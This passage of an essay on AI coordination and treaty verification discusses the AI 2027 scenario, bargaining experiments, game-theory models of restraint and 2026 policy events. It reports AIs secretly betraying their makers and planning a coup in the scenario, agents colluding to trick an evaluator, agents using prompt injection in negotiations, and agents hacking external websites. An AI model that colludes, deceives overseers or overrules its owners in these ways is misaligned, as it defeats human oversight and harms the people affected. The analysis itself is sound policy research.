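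Neither country has to trust the other, because cheating becomes riskier as the replacement goes on. If one country breaks the treaty when 30% of its chips run Consensus-1, it has to fight all of its rival's forces and 30% of its own infrastructure. It could hide a few data centres, but once most of its machines ran Consensus-1, they would search for the hidden data centres.

*AI 2027* has two endings, and the deal between the AIs holds in both. In one, both AIs are misaligned, and their successor, Consensus-1, inherits their goals and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the American AI is loyal to its makers, but the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its country in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a public treaty as a decoy, and the system that enforces it also enforces their secret deal. A coup the AIs planned overthrows the Chinese government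 around 2030.

The scheme depends on getting a superintelligence to follow a text reliably, which *AI 2027* admits is impossible today. Once developers can make an AI follow a company's principles, they should be able to make one follow a treaty. Until then, a government that can't tell whether its own AI is loyal can't rely on that AI to design the treaty's enforcer. Consensus-1 therefore still needs the theory of alignment that plex wants.

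Consensus-1 also goes well beyond coordination, because an enforcer that no party can resist, and that the parties cannot amend even if they all agree, is a singleton. In a comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 follow-up with more companies in the race, one reader describes Consensus-1 as ruling the Earth, limiting one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, leaving the rest for people to buy and sell, and enforcing these limits with robotic police.

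### Disagreements about what is fair

Even with perfect enforcement, the parties would still have to agree on a deal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even superintelligent negotiators could fail to do so. Suppose one AI offers another 40% of a disputed territory, but the second has committed itself to refuse anything under 45% to avoid being exploited. They go to war, although both would have preferred an even split. More intelligence might not help, because there are several reasonable rules for dividing things, and different rules favour different parties.

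People can also fail to reach agreements because their standards of fairness differ. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42–48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. AI systems trained separately by different developers might differ as much, and developers couldn't easily compare the systems' standards, which are only implicit in their neural networks. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers agree on compatible training methods or build a joint system. Agreeing should be easier for developers now than for their AIs later, because the developers don't yet know whom each rule would favour.

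### Experiments on mediation and bargaining

Experiments have so far tested AI on much smaller disputes. A well-known early example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. People in Britain wrote their opinions on political questions, and the AI drafted statements that it predicted their group would support. The group's members criticised the best draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the discussions left groups less divided. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the AI's first drafts gave majority and minority opinions their proper weight, but its revisions gave minority opinions too much.

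A 56% preference is a small lead, and the researchers put more emphasis on speed, fairness and scale. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that although an AI can combine thousands of opinions, the process is still limited by people having to read, write and come back. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save a lot of time, but people who sent a representative would miss the chance to change their own minds.

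Angry disputes are a harder test. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. An AI played the buyer, who believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey and demanded a refund. Each side had posted a bad review of the other. An AI based on GPT-5 mediated some disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

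| | AI mediator | No mediator | Untrained human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended without a deal | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | – | 7% |

The differences in how many disputes failed could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The AI did calm sellers down. The negative emotion in their messages, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 just before it spoke to 0.18 just after, while human mediators made no significant difference. The AI also seemed to find better deals when the two sides cared about different things, though this result was only marginally significant. The human mediators were untrained, and professionals might have done better. Both the AI and the human mediators could also see how much each side cared about each issue, which rival governments would be reluctant to reveal.

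AI agents that negotiate with each other often agree without being satisfied. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) used language models to play the people in legal disputes. Agents with a compromising strategy settled 95% of the time but scored only 55.7 for satisfaction. Agents that accommodated the other side scored 75.5 for consensus and 53.4 for satisfaction. An agent that gives in so easily would poorly represent someone who has to live with the result.

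For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to do better, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some agents also used prompt injection, sending text designed to make the other side's AI follow new instructions. This supports the worry that stronger agents will cheat weaker ones, and a person whose agent was tricked might never find out.

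Agents that share a resource have to restrain themselves repeatedly. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested whether language models can do this, using a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five copies of a model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave each month doubles, up to that limit, so they can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they take 12 tonnes each, the lake is empty in the third month. Most models ruined the lake and similar resources, and even the best sustained them for a year in fewer than 54% of runs.

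Much stronger models now exist, so these failure rates probably no longer apply. Newer models may still benefit from what helped these agents, which did better when they could talk to each other and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. GovSim left out an important difficulty, because its agents were copies of one model and had no rival owners to serve.

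### AIs that make deals without people

AIs that are good at making deals could also combine against everybody else. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, which avoids some of that but makes it harder to keep managers working in the owners' interests. AIs might find merging much easier than companies do, because they could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals, as the AIs do with Consensus-1.

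In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs that can merge won't need laws to keep peace among themselves, so those laws may not last. Robin Hanson had suggested that the same laws could protect humans living like pensioners in a robot economy. Dai also thinks merging could put controllable AIs at a disadvantage. An AI that lets a human shut it down seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so it would miss out on any power the merger brought.

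FairBot and PrudentBot suggest how AIs might exclude people even without merging. FairBot defects against anyone whose cooperation it can't prove, and no program can prove what a human will do. PrudentBot also exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally. AIs that relied on proofs of cooperation could therefore have excellent reasons to trust one another but no reason to trust people.

The researcher Matthew Barnett replies that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. Today's AIs can't merge, and he expects them to get better at coordinating step by step. Power would then concentrate slowly enough for people to notice and pull back if the harms became too great. He thinks people will hand over control while AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans, so humans will never face a perfectly united group of AIs while humans are still in charge. He also expects law to survive,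 since even powerful parties usually lose less by following it than by going to war.

Barnett is right about current AI. A neural network has no explicit list of goals that another network could read and combine with its own, so mergers face the same obstacle as FairBot's proofs. But copies of one model already have very similar goals and may not need to merge, and a company can run millions of them. His argument also offers little reassurance about what happens after the handover. Even before the handover, each company might see the danger growing and still let its AIs join profitable alliances to avoid falling behind.

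AIs may also cooperate in ways their developers didn't intend. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Many safety methods rely on AIs to check each other's work, so Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling how much these AIs can learn about one another.

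Krier's and Ammann's plans need AIs to know something about each other, since they can't make reliable deals otherwise. Developers might combine this with isolation by letting the AIs that trade prove they will keep particular contracts, while isolating the AIs that audit them. In the less deadly ending of *AI 2027*, developers cut off the shared memory of half a million copies of an AI they suspect. When they question isolated versions of it about its past research, the versions contradict each other because they can't agree on a story.

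## Whether rival states and companies can restrain one another

Governments cannot yet rely on AI to enforce their treaties, so rival states and companies would still have to restrain one another by monitoring each other and answering a breach with a breach of their own. Whether this would work for advanced AI depends mostly on how soon each side would notice cheating and how much a cheater could gain before then.

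### An illustration of repeated restraint

In a made-up example, two powers choose every year between restraint and racing. Each cell lists power A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they chose only once, both would race, as in Drexler's arms race. Over many years, though, a side that cheats has to expect racing in return. Suppose each side restrains until it notices the other racing, and then races for ever. Write *δ* for how much a side values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Restraint pays at least as well as cheating if:

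$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

If both governments keep to restraint, each gets a payoff of 3 every year. A government that breaks it gets 5 this year and 1 every year after. Restraint is therefore at least as good for any government that values next year at least half as much as this one, which most governments probably do.

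Suppose that cheating stays hidden for four years. The cheating side collects 5 in each of those years before the other side responds, and the condition becomes *δ*⁴ ≥ 1/2, so *δ* must be at least about 0.84. A patient government would still keep the agreement, but one that expected to lose the next election might not.

Both calculations assume that nobody ever wins. Suppose hidden cheating also has a probability *p* of winning permanently, which pays 10 a year, while a cheat who doesn't win gets 1 a year. The first few years hardly matter to a very patient side, so it cheats if:

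$$10p + (1-p) > 3, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{2}{9}$$

That is about 22%. Extra patience no longer protects the agreement, because the prize lasts as long as the punishment. A somewhat less patient side, with *δ* = 0.95, would cheat at about 17%.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If the winner had an even chance of losing control of its AI and ending up with nothing, a win would be worth 5 a year on average, and a very patient side would cheat only if *p* were above 50%. If the chance of losing control were more than 70%, even a side that was sure to win the race would do better not to cheat. Governments' beliefs about alignment could therefore matter as much as their inspectors' findings. The example leaves out the harm that one side's uncontrolled AI would do to the other. That harm gives both sides more reason to want an agreement but doesn't help them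 detect cheating.

### Whether restraint is rational

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the example, this holds if cheating is detected quickly or the prize is small, but not if a secret project has a decent chance of permanent victory. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a game that the two countries play only once and finds that they sabotage each other in equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Much of the difference between these conclusions may come from whether the countries have future rounds of cooperation to lose by cheating.

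Some writers think the Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong model. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), compare AI competition to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can either catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* draws a similar comparison. The table above becomes a stag hunt if the payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a lead in dangerous AI isn't worth much. Neither side would then want to race if it were certain the other would restrain itself. But each would still race if it expected the other to race, and with these numbers it would restrain itself only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same.

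Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman would build that confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, without requiring the two countries to trust each other. Inspectors have an easier job in a stag hunt, where they reassure people who already want to cooperate, than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where they have to catch people who don't. Nobody can be sure in advance which job the inspectors will have.

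Who is ahead also matters. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because the two powers would get transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance between them. This is persuasive if a rival that is close behind can quickly copy a breakthrough, but less so if progress is accelerating, since MacAskill's argument about growth implies that a lead of a few months could become decisive. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. A shared limit on AI capabilities, set somewhat above what either country has today, might suit China better than a freeze, because China could catch up before the limit applied. American negotiators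 would presumably like it less for the same reason.

### What inspectors could count

An agreement to limit AI development would probably start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and very few factories can make them. Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand of them running for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, would perform:

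$$10^4 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (2.6 \times 10^6) \approx 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. To enforce a limit at that level, inspectors would have to notice 10,000 missing H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

Factories could number every chip and report who bought it, and inspectors could visit the owners and check a random sample. If 1% of a declared stock were missing, checking 300 chips would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. But sampling covers only declared chips. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls. Its middle estimate was 140,000, which is 14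 times the number needed for the calculation above. Smuggling would be harder under a treaty that both governments wanted to enforce, but a government that wanted to cheat could smuggle chips itself. China also makes its own AI chips, so Chinese factories would have to number and report theirs too.

Large data centres are difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines during construction. A site with 10,000 needs about 14 megawatts and looks much like other industrial sites. Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites. In May 2025, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that it had trained further on computers around the world. The model was far from the frontier, but its training method, reinforcement learning, suits scattered computers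 because much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which separate machines can do with little communication.

Finding a data centre doesn't tell inspectors what its chips are doing. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check:

1. The chips regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and calculations that led from each fingerprint to the next.
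3. Inspectors choose a few stretches at random and repeat the calculations.
4. If they get a different fingerprint, the record is false.

Anyone repeating the calculations has to load the weights and the training data, which are what companies and governments most want to keep secret. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, think China cannot accept checks that would give third parties access to them. A sealed computer that both sides have examined could repeat the calculations and report only whether the fingerprints match. But entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, which Assadi describes, showed how easily a programmer can rig such a device.

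Several weak methods of checking on AI may work better together than one strong method. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in 2025 that states could eventually use six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If the six were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of catching a given violation, together they would have about an 88% chance. But a police state could probably weaken all three human methods at once. Baker and colleagues warn that some of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested.

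The largest gap concerns abilities that depend little on the size of the initial training run. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports figures that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published in December 2026 on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The models were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but later training led them to score 127 and 142.5, respectively, on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Inspectors who looked only at the first stage would have rated them about the same.

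Better training methods also weaken any fixed limit on computation. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after three years a limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow a model that would take 8 × 10²⁵ today. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limits or restrict research as well. Inspectors could probably spot a forbidden data centre before anyone switched it on, but a new training method running on permitted chips might stay hidden until somebody noticed what the model could do. That kind of delay breaks the agreement in the example.

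### What the ozone treaty shows

plex and Tang disagreed about why the Montreal Protocol got countries to give up ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), such as Freon. Tang credits the deadline, calling the treaty "a technology-forcing regulation", while plex credits cheap substitutes and low stakes.

The history mostly supports Tang on the order of events. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s because few customers would pay more for them while CFCs were legal. It resumed the search in 1986, when regulation began to look likely. Governments signed the treaty in 1987, and factories started making HFC-134a, the main replacement in fridges and car air conditioners, only around 1990. But the treaty at first required industrial countries to cut CFCs by only half over about a decade. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990, when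 the substitutes looked workable, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. They therefore set a series of deadlines, each only slightly ahead of the technology.

plex is right about the stakes. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could give them up and carry on much as before. OpenAI or Anthropic would be giving up most of its business if it abandoned frontier AI. The type of benefit differs too. A fridge with a new coolant keeps food just as cold. Bounded AI systems might likewise replace more dangerous ones in medicine or customer service, but no substitute would give a government power over its rivals, if that was what it wanted. The most one could offer such a government is good evidence that nobody else was getting that power either.

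*Lessons from Ozone* (2026) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to its binding schedules for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, its trade sanctions on countries that stayed outside, and above all its Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries paid for poorer ones to adopt alternatives. China and India were sceptical at first, and joined in 1991 and 1992, after governments had agreed to set up the fund. An AI agreement could use similar incentives by denying chips to outsiders and sharing useful models with members. This might well win over countries that mainly want the economic benefits of AI. The United States and China would need stronger incentives to join, since each can already build its own AI.

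The protocol also had a cheating problem. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that worldwide emissions of one of the banned gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. The next year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions later fell. Detection took more than five years even though the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. The delay did limited damage because the ozone layer could absorb a few years of extra emissions, but one successful violation might be enough to defeat an agreement about superintelligence.

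### Missiles that both sides gave up

The stakes in nuclear arms control are closer to those of transformative AI. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, and each country stationed a team outside one of the other's factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans measured the containers leaving the plant and could X-ray them. Banning the whole class made violations easier to prove, because inspectors needed to find only one forbidden missile, whereas a numerical limit would have required a complete count.

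The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence officials later concluded that Russia had begun developing a banned cruise missile, probably by the mid-2000s. They said Russia first tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for other uses, and then at short range from a mobile launcher, which the treaty also allowed. An observer had to combine the two sets of tests to see that the missile was banned. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Tang recalled this ambiguity from Shahar Avin's game.

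Bitter rivals can agree to give up weapons they value and let each other's inspectors in to check. Even if Russia's new missile broke its arms agreement with the United States, as alleged, it couldn't have won Russia a war, because the United States still had thousands of other nuclear weapons. The two countries could risk years of undetected cheating because neither could gain a decisive advantage by it. An AI agreement would have the same protection only if each side kept enough strength to recover after the other had cheated, which is a reason to make one early, while the two sides are still fairly evenly matched.

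### Will it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding rules on frontier AI are currently close to impossible. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology, and international bodies lack both enforcement powers and expertise. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress "may only become possible" once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, most likely because of a crisis. They want governments to prepare by drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines, giving AI safety institutes authority to act in an emergency, and setting up back-channels like the Cold War's red phones.

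There are good precedents for a crisis leading to international coordination. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 led within five months to a convention that required countries to report nuclear accidents. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III standards for banks. But the results of a crisis can be limited. Basel III binds banks only where national authorities adopt it, and nobody can compel a country to follow the Financial Stability Board's recommendations.

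The summer of 2026 was a modest test of the theory that a crisis will bring binding rules. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, and further intrusions came to light in September. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) lists agents that had reached websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and another that had broken into the portal of Australia's Medicare system. Governments and companies responded with speeches and promises, so incidents of this size evidently don't bring binding rules, at least not within a few months. An incident large enough to do so might be one that people can't recover from, so a strategy of waiting for a crisis depends on one that is neither too small nor too large. Preparation still makes sense because drafting a treaty in advance takes little effort, whether or not the right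 crisis comes.

### Speeches and summits

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the third week of September 2026, when the UN General Assembly opened. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an advocacy group that wants much stricter controls on AI. A UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

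A declaration like this one is not legally binding, and two of the most important parties, the American government and the companies, were asking for opposite things. But it makes later steps a little easier, because countries that have publicly agreed on a goal can then argue about how to reach it.

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September. The two countries' best-known earlier understanding dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that the two sides negotiated when and how to announce this, but not how to ensure compliance.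 Each had decided for its own reasons that the restraint was wise. Brookings suggests this as a model for future understandings. It suits cases where neither side wants to cheat, such as keeping unreliable software away from nuclear weapons, but it can't make either side accept a restraint it doesn't want.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the commitment's four points. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of its own board review the reports.

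Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line from the text about possibly turning the steps into law over time, and reports that Trump spoke of naming about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise. For now, Görgen points out, no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a penalty.

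An audit that goes only to a company's own board may help a company that wants to behave well, but it doesn't reassure competitors, who never see the result, and restraint depends on their confidence. The US government's framework for vetting frontier models before release has the same problem. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House said in August it would not publish the framework. Without access to it, China can't adopt matching rules.

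The record on disclosure is also poor. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left it off a published list of incidents. Researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce, not OpenAI, discovered the intrusions into the American government sites. A company that doesn't know what its agents have done can't report it, even if it sincerely promised to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning a joint standards body for early 2027 that would define how companies report incidents, but the three companies would be writing rules for themselves.

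Most of the enforceable duties came from elsewhere. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI also faces a class-action lawsuit under California's computer-fraud law over the Hugging Face attack. A million dollars is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, but Taiwan changed Meta's behaviour by threatening fines larger than Meta's profits there. Aguirre wants every country to use the same kind of leverage and shut its market to companies that don't meet basic safety requirements, which a large group of countries could do without waiting for the United States or China.

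### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

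Pachocki's measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after its first stage of training. A lower score means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI measures perplexity on code that it has kept out of training, and reports its logarithm, known as the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the models' uncertainty fell from the equivalent of a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments to a choice among 2.1. Companies would not cross the first limit until their methods of monitoring AI had reached a concrete milestone.

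A single number is appealing because rivals can agree on it in advance. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own figures. He noted that each company measures its models on its own private code, so a score of 0.8 at one company needn't mean the same as 0.8 at another. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether a score had changed because the model had improved or because the test had changed. A common test would make companies' scores comparable, but only if a neutral body kept it secret, since any company that obtained the test could train on it.

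Kaplan's second objection is harder to address. If companies capped only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns may be more dangerous. The figures for GPT-4o and o1 show how much later training can improve ability without changing the capped score. In arms control, a limit on one weapon has often shifted spending to another. Kaplan's post also discusses evaluators who work inside the companies, whereas OpenAI's two essays name no outside checks. Embedded evaluators could monitor the later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure, provided the companies let them publish their findings.

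*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the OpenAI essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is somewhat unfair, since an agreed threshold with a condition attached would be a limit if the companies kept to it. But OpenAI named neither an outside verifier nor a penalty, and "evolving" limits can be raised whenever they become inconvenient. Altman and Brockman also say OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, companies can sometimes stop on their own for a while. In the example, though, a side that restrains itself alone gets 0 a year, and nobody will accept that for long.

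### Banning superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should go much further and prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. This is almost the reverse of preparing for a crisis, and it doesn't rely on a crisis being large enough to prompt action but small enough to recover from.

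In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty for such a ban. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI, and would track chips and how they are used. The coalition would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. People could still use today's safe AI applications.

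The main objection to a ban is that a single violation anywhere may be enough to defeat it. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI could make the limits they propose less effective, and that the political will for them doesn't yet exist. Governments would also have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it. Görgen reports that on the day of the White House commitment, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but keep the same legal definition. A ban that used this definition would outlaw even spam filters. Limits on computation are easier to define and inspect, but computation is only an approximate measure of what people fear.

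Supporters of a ban can answer that nobody gains by building a superintelligence that nobody can control. In the example, a government that thought it had more than a 70% chance of losing control would have no reason to cheat, however likely it was to finish first. A ban would need far fewer inspectors if governments believed this. But all of them would have to believe it, and keep believing it while their own laboratories reported progress on alignment. Governments would be more tempted to break the ban if a breakthrough made superintelligence safer to build.

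### A pact to punish defectors

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), David Manheim proposes a way to make cheating less attractive without any new institution. Companies and countries would publicly agree that anyone who gained by breaking a widely endorsed agreement on AI should lose more than they had gained. The enforcer would be a future superintelligence, which would probably know about the pact because developers would train later models on texts that include it. If it cared about fairness, it might refuse to reward the people who had built it by breaking the agreement, or might punish them. Anyone thinking of cheating would have to allow for this possibility.

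In the example, suppose a cheat thinks there is a 20% chance that its own AI would enforce the pact. If the AI only withheld the prize, a win would be worth 8 a year on average, and a very patient side would need about a 29% chance of winning before it cheated, up from 22%. If the AI instead imposed a loss of 10 a year, a win would be worth 6 on average, and that side would need a 40% chance. Punishing cheats by more than they gained therefore makes a real difference even if enforcement is unlikely. Signing the pact would also require almost no sacrifice.

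The main objection is that a party to the pact could cheat by building an AI that obeys its makers and ignores the pact. Developers already work hard to make models follow instructions, and a party planning to cheat could filter the pact out of the training data or train the model to disregard it. Manheim admits that this is possible but thinks it would be self-defeating, because an AI that doesn't care about promises isn't trustworthy. This is a good warning for anyone who believes that an AI that disregards promises to others can't be trusted by its makers either. A government with a loyal army may not believe that, since it doesn't expect its soldiers to mutiny if it breaks a treaty.

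One drawback of the pact is that, for it to work, developers would need to build AI systems willing to overrule their owners whenever they judged that the owners had cheated. Rivals will often accuse each other of cheating first, as the United States and Russia did over missiles, and the AI would have to decide which of them to punish. Manheim claims only that the pact would shift incentives "at least marginally", and it might do that as an addition to an agreement with inspectors.

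## The main alternatives and what each assumes

Even Manheim's pact, which countries would give up almost nothing to sign, needs rivals to sign it. Writers who would rather not rely on that propose putting one authority in charge, working out how to align AI before anyone builds it, threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead, or studying how societies behave before trying to change our own.

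### A single authority, on purpose

When Bostrom defined the singleton in 2005, he left open whether the world should have one. His best argument for it came in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A few people among billions would have done it, and the threat of punishment would not have stopped those willing to die.

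He thinks a civilisation that draws such a ball will survive only if its police can stop any small group anywhere and some global authority can stop any state. Those two powers together come close to a singleton. In one version of the policing he considers, everyone wears cameras and microphones, and he admits that a bad government could abuse this surveillance.

The number of AI projects matters too. Suppose ten independent laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of releasing something catastrophic. The chance of at least one such release within a decade is about 63%, compared with about 10% for a single laboratory at the same annual risk. A single laboratory might also take more care because it has no competitors. But if its AI is misaligned or its directors are tyrants, no rival can stop them, and the lock-in that MacAskill describes becomes much easier.

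Proposals for AI differ mainly in how the authority would come about. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence, and thinks it should, partly because start-ups can't keep their secrets from China. He wants the United States far enough ahead to use some of its lead to work on safety, and thinks a lead of two years instead of two months could be decisive. His plan depends on foreign governments falling behind and not interfering, but doesn't need their consent.

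In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI, with a moratorium for everybody else. Setting this up would take at least as much agreement as a treaty with inspectors, because members would hand over the work to the consortium as well as accept limits on it.

### Alignment theory first

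plex puts less weight on who is in charge, because an authority that can't align its AI will not stay in charge for long. The theory plex wants would produce AI that is robust in three ways. It stays pointed at good things when other AIs try to manipulate it, unless they are dramatically more capable. Nobody can use it to build an unaligned system. And it doesn't fall out of good behaviour under reasonable circumstances, partly because it defends itself against doing so.

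The theory would also have to settle what "good" means. Since plex expects a capable enough AI to game any handmade list of measures, a reliable list would have to follow from a solution to moral philosophy. Tang considers moral philosophy fairly easy for one small community and hard only for everyone at once. plex worries that many local answers that each look fine up close could add up to something terrible that no community notices.

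A result from 2013 shows how hard even an idealised version of the problem is. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff consider an AI that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule:

1. The AI can't foresee everything its successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's proofs in general.
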